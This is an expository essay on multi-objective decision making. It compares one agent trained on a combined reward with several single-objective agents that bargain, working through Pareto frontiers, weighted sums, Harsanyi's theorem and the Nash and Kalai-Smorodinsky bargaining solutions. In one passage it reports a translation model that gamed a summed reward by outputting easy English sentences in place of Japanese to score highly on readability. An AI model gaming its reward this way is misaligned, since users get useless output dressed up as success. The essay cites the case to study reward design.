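# One agent with a combined reward, or several single-objective agents that bargain: which finds better tradeoffs

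## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

Multi-objective decision making is the study of choices in which a gain on one goal usually means a loss on another. For example, the operator of a water reservoir wants to generate electricity, supply farms downstream and prevent floods, but storing more water for the farms raises the risk of a flood. There are two ways to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that controls the dam and balances these objectives. Engineers can combine the objectives into a single number and train one agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to make that number as large as possible. Or they can give each objective its own agent and have the agents either bargain over a joint course of action or argue before a third party that chooses one. Which design finds better tradeoffs is a machine learning question, but economists and legal scholars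 have studied closely related questions for decades.

The single agent is the usual choice. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the reservoir to show how engineers typically build one. They attach a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to the power output at each time step, and a negative reward to each step in which the farms go short of water. Then they train the agent, adjust the numbers and retrain it until its behaviour looks acceptable. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports that most researchers who train robots with reinforcement learning merge several reward terms into one. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call the same step the common practice for language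 models, which have to be accurate, concise, clear and safe at once.

Hayes and colleagues object to this routine. The engineer tries only a few of the possible combinations, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. The effect of changing the numbers is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity. And the engineer ends up making a choice that in this case belongs to a government. The survey gives the example of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. One research team trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several ways of combining the two aims and found controllers that did better. The later team did not give each aim its own agent, so it is possible to improve on a poor hand-tuned reward without separate agents.

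### Where each design resolves the conflict

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built both designs for the same task. A simulated creature moves around a grid that holds four resources, analogous to food and water. It has four internal stores that run down steadily, and it has to keep each one near a target level. It sees only the squares around it and the state of its own stores. Staying where one resource is plentiful fills one store while the others drain.

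The monolithic agent is one learner trained on a combined reward. It earns reward whenever a step reduces an overall measure of how far the four stores are from their targets. The formula for that measure sets how much thirst outweighs how much hunger, so conflicts between needs are settled before learning begins. The modular agent has four learners controlling one body. Each learner earns reward only for its own store and estimates how much future reward each possible move would bring it. The program settles conflicts between the learners only when it chooses an action, by adding up the four estimates for each move and taking the move with the highest total.

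The four learners do not bargain, though, because they make no offers and cannot refuse a move. Adding their estimates with equal weight is itself a rule for trading one need against another.

In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model actually negotiate. They receive opposing instructions, such as to minimize cost and to maximize quality, and try to resolve a dilemma in conversation. After each turn, a separate judge model checks whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, one copy writes up the plan and the judge model scores it from 0 to 5; otherwise the score is 0. The conflict and its resolution both take place in the dialogue, but the score used as the reward measures the final plan against one common standard, not against either copy's instructions. Only one copy learns from this reward,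 while the other is a frozen duplicate. The two are therefore objective-specific agents (agents trained or instructed to pursue a single objective) only because of their instructions.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and Yu, 2026) instead has the objectives compete to influence a single language model, which takes all the actions. It treats each objective as a player that offers the model incentives for particular tokens, the words or word fragments that make up its text. The model's behaviour depends on the equilibrium of these offers, a state in which no player gains by changing only its own offers. The method needs no retraining.

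These systems show that "one agent" and "several agents" are the ends of a range. Describing a design requires stating separately what each agent is rewarded for, who acts, and at which stage the objectives are traded off.

### A robot with a fixed budget

A small example lets us define the remaining terms exactly. A robot divides a fixed budget of 1 between speed and safety. If safety gets the share *y*, the speed score is *a* = 1 − *y* and the safety score is *b* = √*y*. The square root gives safety diminishing returns. The first quarter of the budget raises the safety score from 0 to 0.5, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 takes the other three quarters. By contrast, each unit of budget moved from speed to safety lowers the speed score by the same amount.

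A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. For the reservoir, a policy links water levels and seasons to gate openings; for the robot, it is a choice of *y*. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. It is the sum of γ*ᵏ* *r*ₖ₊₁ over all steps *k* = 0, 1, 2, …, where *r*ₖ₊₁ is the reward that follows step *k* and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With several objectives, the agent receives a reward vector at every step, which is a list with one number per objective, so the return is also a list. The robot makes only one decision, so its return is the pair (*a*, *b*).

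Lists of scores are harder to rank than single numbers. Spending a quarter of the budget on safety gives (0.75, 0.5), and spending half gives about (0.5, 0.71). Neither pair is higher on both scores. A policy that spends a quarter of the budget on safety and 0.55 on speed, and wastes the rest, gives (0.55, 0.5). This is worse than (0.75, 0.5) because speed is lower and safety is the same.

The feasible set contains every combination of scores that some policy can achieve. For the robot, these are all the pairs with *a* and *b* at least 0 and *a* + *b*² at most 1, if we count policies that waste part of the budget. The Pareto frontier contains the feasible combinations in which no score can be raised without lowering another. Since *y* = *b*², a robot that uses its whole budget has *a* + *b*² = 1, and this curve is its frontier. It runs from (1, 0), all speed, to (0, 1), all safety, and bulges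 outward.

A single agent needs some way to rank the points on that curve. A scalarization is any rule that turns several rewards into one number for an agent to maximize. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. For the robot, that is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and someone has to supply *w*₁ and *w*₂. The example gives no reason to value a tenth of a point of speed the same as a tenth of a point of safety, because the two scores measure different things.

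*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines a bargaining problem as the same feasible set plus a disagreement point, which is the scores each side gets if no agreement is reached. If the robot stays switched off until a speed agent and a safety agent agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). If it falls back on a factory setting, the disagreement point is that setting's scores. A bargaining solution is a rule that uses these two inputs to pick one feasible point. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the sides' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

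The two designs differ in how they treat the disagreement point. An ordinary weighted sum does not take it into account, so maximizing the sum can leave one side worse off than no deal would. For this reason, Baumann notes, theorists do not usually count maximizing the plain sum of scores as a bargaining solution. Whether this is a defect depends on whose interests the scores represent. A safety agent inside a robot has no welfare to protect, so people may well accept a result below its no-deal score. They have more reason to object if each agent represents a different group of users.

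### Arbiters and legal procedure

If objective-specific agents cannot or should not reach a deal themselves, they need an arbiter, which is a person, model or rule that decides based on input from each side. In the grid experiment, the arbiter is a line of code that adds numbers. When the arbiter is a person or a language model that has to learn the facts from parties with a stake in the decision, the arrangement starts to resemble a trial.

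Lawyers distinguish two kinds of legal procedure. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a passive arbiter decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter controls the search for evidence. These are pure types, and Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the difference as a matter of degree, with a continuous variable for the weight of the judge's own inquiries. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) reject the common view that continental European civil courts differ from American ones by being inquisitorial. Evidence about the two procedures therefore does not necessarily apply to differences between the two groups of countries.

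Legal research is relevant to AI design because legal systems face a similar choice between letting two partisans each build a case and having one neutral investigator look at everything. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes the tradeoff as one between the parties' superior information and the neutrality of an idealized inquisitorial court, and in its model neither procedure dominates the other. The parallel is limited because much of a court's work is to find out what happened, and its findings can be right or wrong. The number of accidents that a given speed will cause is also a question of fact, but how much speed to give up for safety is not.

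### Three meanings of "better"

Finding better tradeoffs can mean picking a better point on the frontier. By definition, no point there beats another on every objective, so which point is better depends on what people want. Someone who cares mostly about safety will prefer (0.5, 0.71) to (0.75, 0.5), while someone in a hurry will prefer the second point. To show that bargaining chooses better compromises, one has to show that its rule matches people's considered preferences more closely than the weights an engineer would otherwise have picked.

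Finding better tradeoffs can also mean reaching the frontier faster or more reliably in training, since a learner may never find the excellent policies available to it. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives on small language models that had to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On one model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the other two scores improved. On another, the same training procedure raised all three scores under most of the methods. This contrast suggests that much of the loss came from how training went on a particular model rather than from a conflict that every policy would face. Dulberg and colleagues also report gains in training. Their modular agent learned to keep its stores stable sooner and needed almost no random experimentation. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and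 adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew. Neither result shows that separate learners choose a better balance between needs such as food and water.

Finally, a design can be better because it produces better information about consequences. The formula *b* = √*y* is an assumption about how much safety a given budget buys, and in practice somebody has to check it. If a quarter of the budget yields a safety score of 0.3 instead of 0.5, every compromise calculated from the formula is based on the wrong frontier, even if the rule that picked it is fair. An agent whose only task is to defend safety might look for the accidents that the formula misses.

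Such an agent must have something to add, though. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing groups of language models with single ones, proves that if the agents hold no relevant evidence beyond what all of them share, talking to each other cannot add information about the answer. Agents with separate evidence can add information, sometimes a great deal. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. All three together can work out the answer, but any two of them can only guess.

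Agents can disagree about which compromise to choose, and their disagreement can also bring out information, but evidence about one of these effects does not carry over to the other. A group whose members know every relevant fact could still need a bargaining rule to settle on a compromise. Two advocates could also bring out every relevant fact for a single decision maker, who then chooses using a weighted sum of the objectives.

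### What a fair comparison holds equal

Several agents usually use more resources than one, and this alone can make them look better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows this with published results on debates among five language-model agents. Averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, the debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer from one model. A majority vote over five independent answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%. Under his method, researchers therefore record six resources for both sides of a comparison: reasoning text, total text, money, time, number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools.

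In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same limit on intermediate reasoning text. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat groups at every limit except the smallest, where no system could reason usefully. Tran and Kiela explain that the messages agents send each other are extracts from the source material, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the material does. They add that groups may catch up when a single model makes poor use of a long or noisy text. The results show that gains from extra computation can easily be mistaken for gains from using several agents. They do not settle which design chooses better compromises, because each question has one correct answer and involves no tradeoff between objectives.

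For a fair comparison, the two designs must start with the same knowledge of what people want, as well as equal data and computation. If designers choose the bargaining system's disagreement point after long talks with users, but an engineer guesses the single agent's weights, the test measures the difference in what was known about users rather than the difference between the designs.

In the grid experiment, Dulberg and colleagues matched the two agents carefully. Both had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and both discounted future reward at the rate that suited the monolithic agent best. Yet the agents pursued slightly different goals. Suppose one creature has a single store 4 units off target, and another has all four stores 2 units off. The monolithic agent's formula, the square root of the summed fourth powers, gives 16 for the first state and 8 for the second. The modular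 agent's four rewards add up to a sum of squares, which gives 16 for both. The researchers graded both agents on the plain sum of deviations, which is 4 for the first state and 8 for the second. The monolithic agent therefore learned from a measure that ranks these two states in the opposite order from the test. All three measures are lowest when every store is on target, so the mismatch may have mattered little in a world where the creature can meet all its needs, but it could determine which design appears to win where some needs must go unmet.

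## What one agent with a combined reward can and cannot reach

A weighted sum turns the choice of a policy into an ordinary maximization problem. For the robot with a fixed budget, the agent chooses the safety share *y* that maximizes *w*₁(1 − *y*) + *w*₂√*y*. If both weights are 1, shifting budget to safety lowers speed at a constant rate of 1 and raises the safety score at a rate of 1/(2√*y*). The gain exceeds the loss as long as √*y* is below 0.5, so the agent stops at *y* = 0.25, where *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.5.

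Now suppose an engineer reports safety on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and leaves the weights alone. The robot and its accidents are the same, but the agent now maximizes 1 − *y* + 10√*y*. Extra safety adds more to this reward than the lost speed subtracts all the way up to *y* = 1, so the agent puts the whole budget into safety and ends at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 (on the original scale). Dividing the safety weight by 10 undoes the change. A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two units, and "equal weights" has no definite meaning unless the units are specified.

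The same problem arises in language models. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. With several rewards, standard GRPO adds them up before comparing answers, so a reward whose scores vary widely between answers dominates. If two equally weighted, uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives them correlations with the training signal of about 0.2 and 0.98 respectively.

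In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of a reward for accuracy and a reward for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Over the whole test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The researchers then rescaled each reward to the same spread before adding, which makes the result independent of the units. This time both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate model rated the new translations better overall than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the plain sum.

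Rescaling stops the choice of units from affecting the tradeoff, but it doesn't measure how much people value each objective. It makes one standard deviation of readability count as much as one standard deviation of accuracy, which is just another convention. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* instead preserves the relative sizes of the reward terms by design.

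Even sensible weights may fail to take effect in training. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better than giving the harder one a larger weight. A conditional reward like this is no longer a weighted sum, but a single agent can still maximize it.

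### Supporting weights

The robot's feasible set can be drawn as a region on a graph, with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the ratio of the weights sets how steep it is. Raising the sum moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The agent chooses the last point of the region that the line touches as it moves outward.

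This also works in reverse if the region is convex, meaning that a straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. At any point on the frontier of a convex region, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The line's slope gives the supporting weights, under which that point maximizes the weighted sum. For the robot, a point with safety score *b* has supporting weights in the ratio *w*₂/*w*₁ = 2*b*. Someone who wants about (0.5, 0.71) has to weight safety 1.41 times as heavily as speed. Any ratio of 2 or more leads to the corner (0, 1), so doubling the safety reward would have had the same effect as multiplying it by 10.

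If the feasible set is convex, any efficient compromise that separate agents reach by bargaining also maximizes some weighted sum of their objectives. Bargaining might still help find that compromise when nobody knows the right weights in advance.

But the agent may not pick a point even if it has supporting weights. Suppose the safety score were *b* = *y*, so that the frontier was the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Equal weights would give every point on it a total of 1, so an even split would be no better than any other point. Even slightly unequal weights would send the agent to one end.

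Straight edges like this are normal in reinforcement learning. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) deals with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. When policies may randomize, the achievable long-run returns form a convex region with flat sides. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, and the points between two neighbouring corners are mixtures of the two. As an engineer changes the weights, the best policy can stay the same and then jump to the next corner. This is one reason adjusting a combined reward has unpredictable effects.

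### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have a further argument for weighted sums, which concerns what a reasonable overall preference looks like rather than which points an agent can reach. It comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi considered a group of people and an observer who judges on behalf of them all. The theorem makes these assumptions:

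- Each person's preferences over prospects, including lotteries, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A person can compare any two prospects and ranks them consistently. Mixing the same chance of some other prospect into both does not change which is better (independence), and no prospect is infinitely better than another (continuity).
- The observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
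- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer (Pareto indifference).
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities with fixed weights, plus a constant.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the central step with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. The observer must then be indifferent too. If the value of both getting coconuts is 0, half the value of pleasing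 both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

The theorem gives little help with choosing the weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Pareto indifference alone allows even negative weights. Ruling these out requires the further assumption that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. The weights also depend on how each person's utility is scaled. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so one can choose units that make all the weights equal to 1. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions still has to decide how much safety to give up for a point of speed.

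Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. A single reward of this kind can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for trading off several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rules such as "make the worse score as high as possible" and "maximize safety first, and use speed only to break ties".

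They ask for a correct ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. If the only requirement is that a particular deterministic policy ranks first, some Markovian reward always meets it. But to write that reward, the engineer would already have to know the desired policy.

### Frontiers with a dent

Without convexity, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the robot can run only three programs. The fast program scores (1, 0) on speed and safety, the safe program scores (0, 1) and the balanced program scores (0.4, 0.4). No program beats the balanced one on both scores, so it lies on the Pareto frontier. With a weight of *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on safety, the balanced program always totals 0.4. The fast program totals *w* and the safe one 1 − *w*, and the larger of these is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights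 selects the balanced program.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an agent must choose a single option and a weighted sum misses some of the Pareto-optimal ones. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) treats dents in the Pareto front as a practical problem for language models, because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. Its method changes the weights during training to address this.

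If the robot flips a coin before each run to choose between the fast and the safe program, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). This beats the balanced program on both objectives, but each run scores 0 on one of them.

Whether this matters depends on how people judge the results. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, distinguish between judging the average outcome over many runs and judging each run separately before averaging. In their example, a commuter with a monthly travel budget who has to be on time at least 75% of the time can judge the month as a whole, while someone who must never be late has to judge each trip. Suppose the robot's owner judges results by the lower of the two scores. The coin flip then gets 0.5 if the owner judges the averages but 0 if the owner judges each run, while the balanced program gets 0.4 either way.

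Each version of this standard conflicts with one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Applied to the averages, the standard gives 0 to both the fast program and the safe one but 0.5 to a coin flip between them. Independence requires a lottery between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond defended this kind of preference for a coin flip in 1967. If two people have equal claims to a prize they cannot divide, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. Defenders of independence reply that, by the same reasoning, the two people should toss the coin again once it has landed.

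The standard conflicts with Pareto indifference when it is applied to each run, because it ranks a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) above a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though speed and safety each average 0.5 in both. These are the two lotteries from the fruit example. Overriding Ann and Bob's indifference needs a justification, but speed and safety scores have no welfare, so a robot's owner can reasonably insist that neither fails completely in any run. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a weaker argument for weighted sums when the objectives measure a machine's performance than when they represent people.

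One agent can choose the balanced program if it maximizes something other than a weighted sum. For example, it can maximize the product of the two scores, which is 0.16 for the balanced program and 0 for the other two. The Nash bargaining solution also maximizes a product, so a single agent can apply it. Maximizing the lower of the two scores works as well. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends the Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a set of target scores and can reach every Pareto-optimal policy with suitable weights. With a target of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for the balanced program and 1 for each of the others.

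*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy that maximizes one of these functions is always Pareto optimal if the function's value rises whenever one objective improves and the rest stay the same. When policies may randomize, that policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. The lower-score rule does not meet the condition because it treats (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) as equally good, so an agent that follows it could give up safety without gaining anything on the other objective.

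Training an agent to maximize a product of totals is harder than training it on a weighted sum, because a product can't be split into a separate reward for each step. The value of one more unit of safety depends on how much speed the agent has already accumulated. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can collect one unit of either reward at each step and must maximize the smaller total. Its best choice may depend on what it has collected so far, so it needs a record of past rewards.

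Experiments have also run into trouble. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear functions with proximal policy optimization, a common training method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In theory the functions could reach dented parts of the frontier, but training failed. In one version, the estimates were too noisy for the limit on updates to control. Results were better on *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation test problems. A smoothed Tchebycheff function handled dents better than weighted sums did, though it still had difficulty where the frontier also had gaps.

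Dividing the objectives among several agents does not automatically remove the obstacles a single agent faces. The robot still has the same three programs to choose from, and the system still needs a rule that picks the balanced one.

### Principals with different beliefs

Fixed weights can also fail when the agent's principals (the people or groups it serves) disagree about the facts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure the tint will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

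Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But they could agree that Alice gets all of it if the tint is red and Bob gets all of it if the tint is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, splitting the cake always scores 20, and giving it all to Alice scores 30*w*. The robot gives her everything only if *w* is at least two thirds, and at that weight it never gives Bob everything, even if the tint is green.

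Desai and colleagues proved that the weights have to change over time. At each step, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot observed. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the tint is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. If the principals agree on all probabilities, the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

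A single agent with memory can do this. Desai and colleagues show that it behaves exactly like an agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's predictions are correct and only her utility counts; in the other, the same is true of Bob. The initial weights are the agent's starting probabilities for the two worlds, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

They tested the idea in a small grid world. One principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves would fail 20% of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. In a world where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight dropped to zero at once.

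An agent with memory can still leave the losing principal dissatisfied. Desai and colleagues found that this principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent changed course or a weight reached zero, and they warn that the principal may then be tempted to end the cooperation.

The robot may also be wrong to settle such bets. Pitis (2023) objects in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the result is poor for the group when the agent knows more than its principals. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the tint, while an equal split produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob each average 15 instead of 20. The bet looks attractive only because at least one of them is wrong, and Pitis suggests that designers try to bring Alice's and Bob's beliefs together instead.

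### Objectives with different discount rates

Pitis's own subject is objectives that differ in how quickly future rewards lose value. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding up its discounted play and its discounted work:

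| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent recalculates from that day, compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work, and plays again. This repeats every day, so the agent ends up with the worst plan in the table.

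Pitis proved that this is a general problem. If objectives may have different discount factors, no Markovian reward built from them can represent a combined preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility and Pareto indifference, gives every objective some influence, and never reverses a plan merely because time has passed. Such a reward is possible if the discount factors are equal.

A single agent can solve this problem too, if its weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, play and work both start with a weight of 1, and on the second day their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. The agent then values play at 0.25 and work at 0.27, so it goes to work as planned. It needs to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole past.

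Separate learners do not automatically solve this problem. Suppose one learner handles play, another handles work, each uses its own discount factor, and the program adds their estimates every day, as in the grid experiment with the four resources. Today's choice has no effect on which options are available tomorrow, so each learner's estimates for working and playing differ only by the immediate reward. Play leads by 0.5 in one learner's estimates and work leads by 0.3 in the other's, so the sum always favors play and the system never works. It needs the same shifting weights as the single agent.

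Those weights let the first day's preferences govern every later day, which is hard to defend if people's preferences change or a system serves several generations. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of past weights fade. He tried this in a version of the example in which the agent slowly comes to value playing every ten days. With a fading parameter of 0.9, where 1 means that the first day's plan holds forever, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the original plan. With no influence from the past, the agent plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635.

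## How the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions choose a compromise

An agent can maximize a weighted sum only after someone has supplied the weights. A bargaining solution computes a compromise from the feasible set and the disagreement point instead. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the scores for speed and safety if there is no deal. The Nash solution is the feasible point that maximizes the product

(*a* − *d*₁)(*b* − *d*₂)

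among the points where neither side falls below its disagreement score. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this formula from a few assumptions about what two rational people would accept as a fair deal.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also uses the ideal point (*m*₁, *m*₂), the best score each side could get while the other still gets its disagreement score. It is the frontier point where

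(*a* − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*b* − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂),

so each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that four axioms single out one solution when there are two sides. An axiom in this sense is a condition that a solution has to meet in every bargaining problem.

Suppose the robot with a fixed budget stays switched off without a deal, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Either objective could score 1 with the whole budget, so the ideal point is (1, 1). The Nash solution maximizes (1 − *y*)√*y*, where *y* is safety's share of the budget. The slope of this product is (1 − 3*y*)/(2√*y*), so the product is largest when *y* is one third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both objectives the same score, *b*, so 1 − *b*² = *b* and *b* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

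| Rule | Safety's share of the budget | Speed | Safety | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 1.244 | 0.385 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.382 | 0.618 |

Each rule scores highest on the measure it maximizes, so these numbers give no neutral reason to prefer either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports the same two bargaining results for two people dividing a pie, one of whom is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of their share. Under both solutions, the risk-averse person gets less than half the pie, just as safety gets less than half the budget. If the safety score were *b* = *y*, both solutions would divide the budget evenly.

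### The axioms both solutions satisfy

Both solutions are Pareto efficient. For a designer this rules out waste: the robot uses its whole budget.

Both solutions are also symmetric, meaning that if swapping the two objectives leaves the bargaining problem unchanged, the objectives get equal scores. Their names and order in the code therefore don't affect the result. But a designer may want safety to count for more than speed for reasons that the scores don't capture, and a symmetric rule can't take those reasons into account. A generalized version of the Nash solution can, by raising the gains to different powers. If the robot maximizes *a* × *b*², it spends half its budget on safety and reaches about (0.5, 0.71). The designer then has to choose the exponent, which is no easier to justify than a weight.

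The third shared axiom is invariance to rescaling. Multiplying one side's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the selected policy, provided the disagreement score changes in the same way. When the engineer reports safety on a scale from 0 to 10, every policy's Nash product becomes ten times as large, so the same policy still has the largest one. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, safety's gain and its largest possible gain both grow tenfold, so the fraction stays the same. The robot still spends 33% or 38% of its budget on safety, whereas the agent with equal weights jumped from 25% to 100%.

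Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show why this matters for a model that serves several groups of people. They treat the groups as sides in a bargain, with a crude default, such as predicting the average income for everyone, as the disagreement point. In 2018 census survey data from North Dakota, knowing a worker's age can improve income predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. One common method minimizes the largest absolute gap between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group. It achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the default, by an amount equal to 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

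North Dakota is an extreme case, but Han and colleagues also tested 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature. The two groups' possible improvements were roughly equal, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, in only 27% of the combinations.

Invariance also discards information that a designer may have. If speed and safety are both measured in expected costs to the same company, a gain of a million euros in one is larger than a gain of ten euros in the other. Both bargaining solutions ignore this difference, which a plain sum would count. Han and colleagues therefore present the axioms as a guide to choosing a rule, and do not claim that Kalai-Smorodinsky is always best.

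### Taking policies away

The two solutions respond differently when the feasible set changes. Nash assumed independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing policies other than the chosen one must not change the choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Suppose a regulator forbids every policy with a speed score above 0.7. The Nash solution stays the same, because its speed score of 0.667 is still allowed and it still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes, because the best possible speed score has fallen from 1 to 0.7. The solution must now satisfy *a*/0.7 = *b*. Together with *a* + *b*² = 1, this gives *b*² + 0.7*b* − 1 = 0, so *a* = 0.497 and *b* = 0.709. Safety's share of the budget rises from 38% to 50%, even though the regulator still allows the old compromise, in which both scores were 0.618.

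Kalai-Smorodinsky is harder to use when the feasible set is uncertain, because a designer has to know the best score each objective could reach on its own. An error in the estimate of the robot's top speed changes the compromise, even if the robot will never drive that fast.

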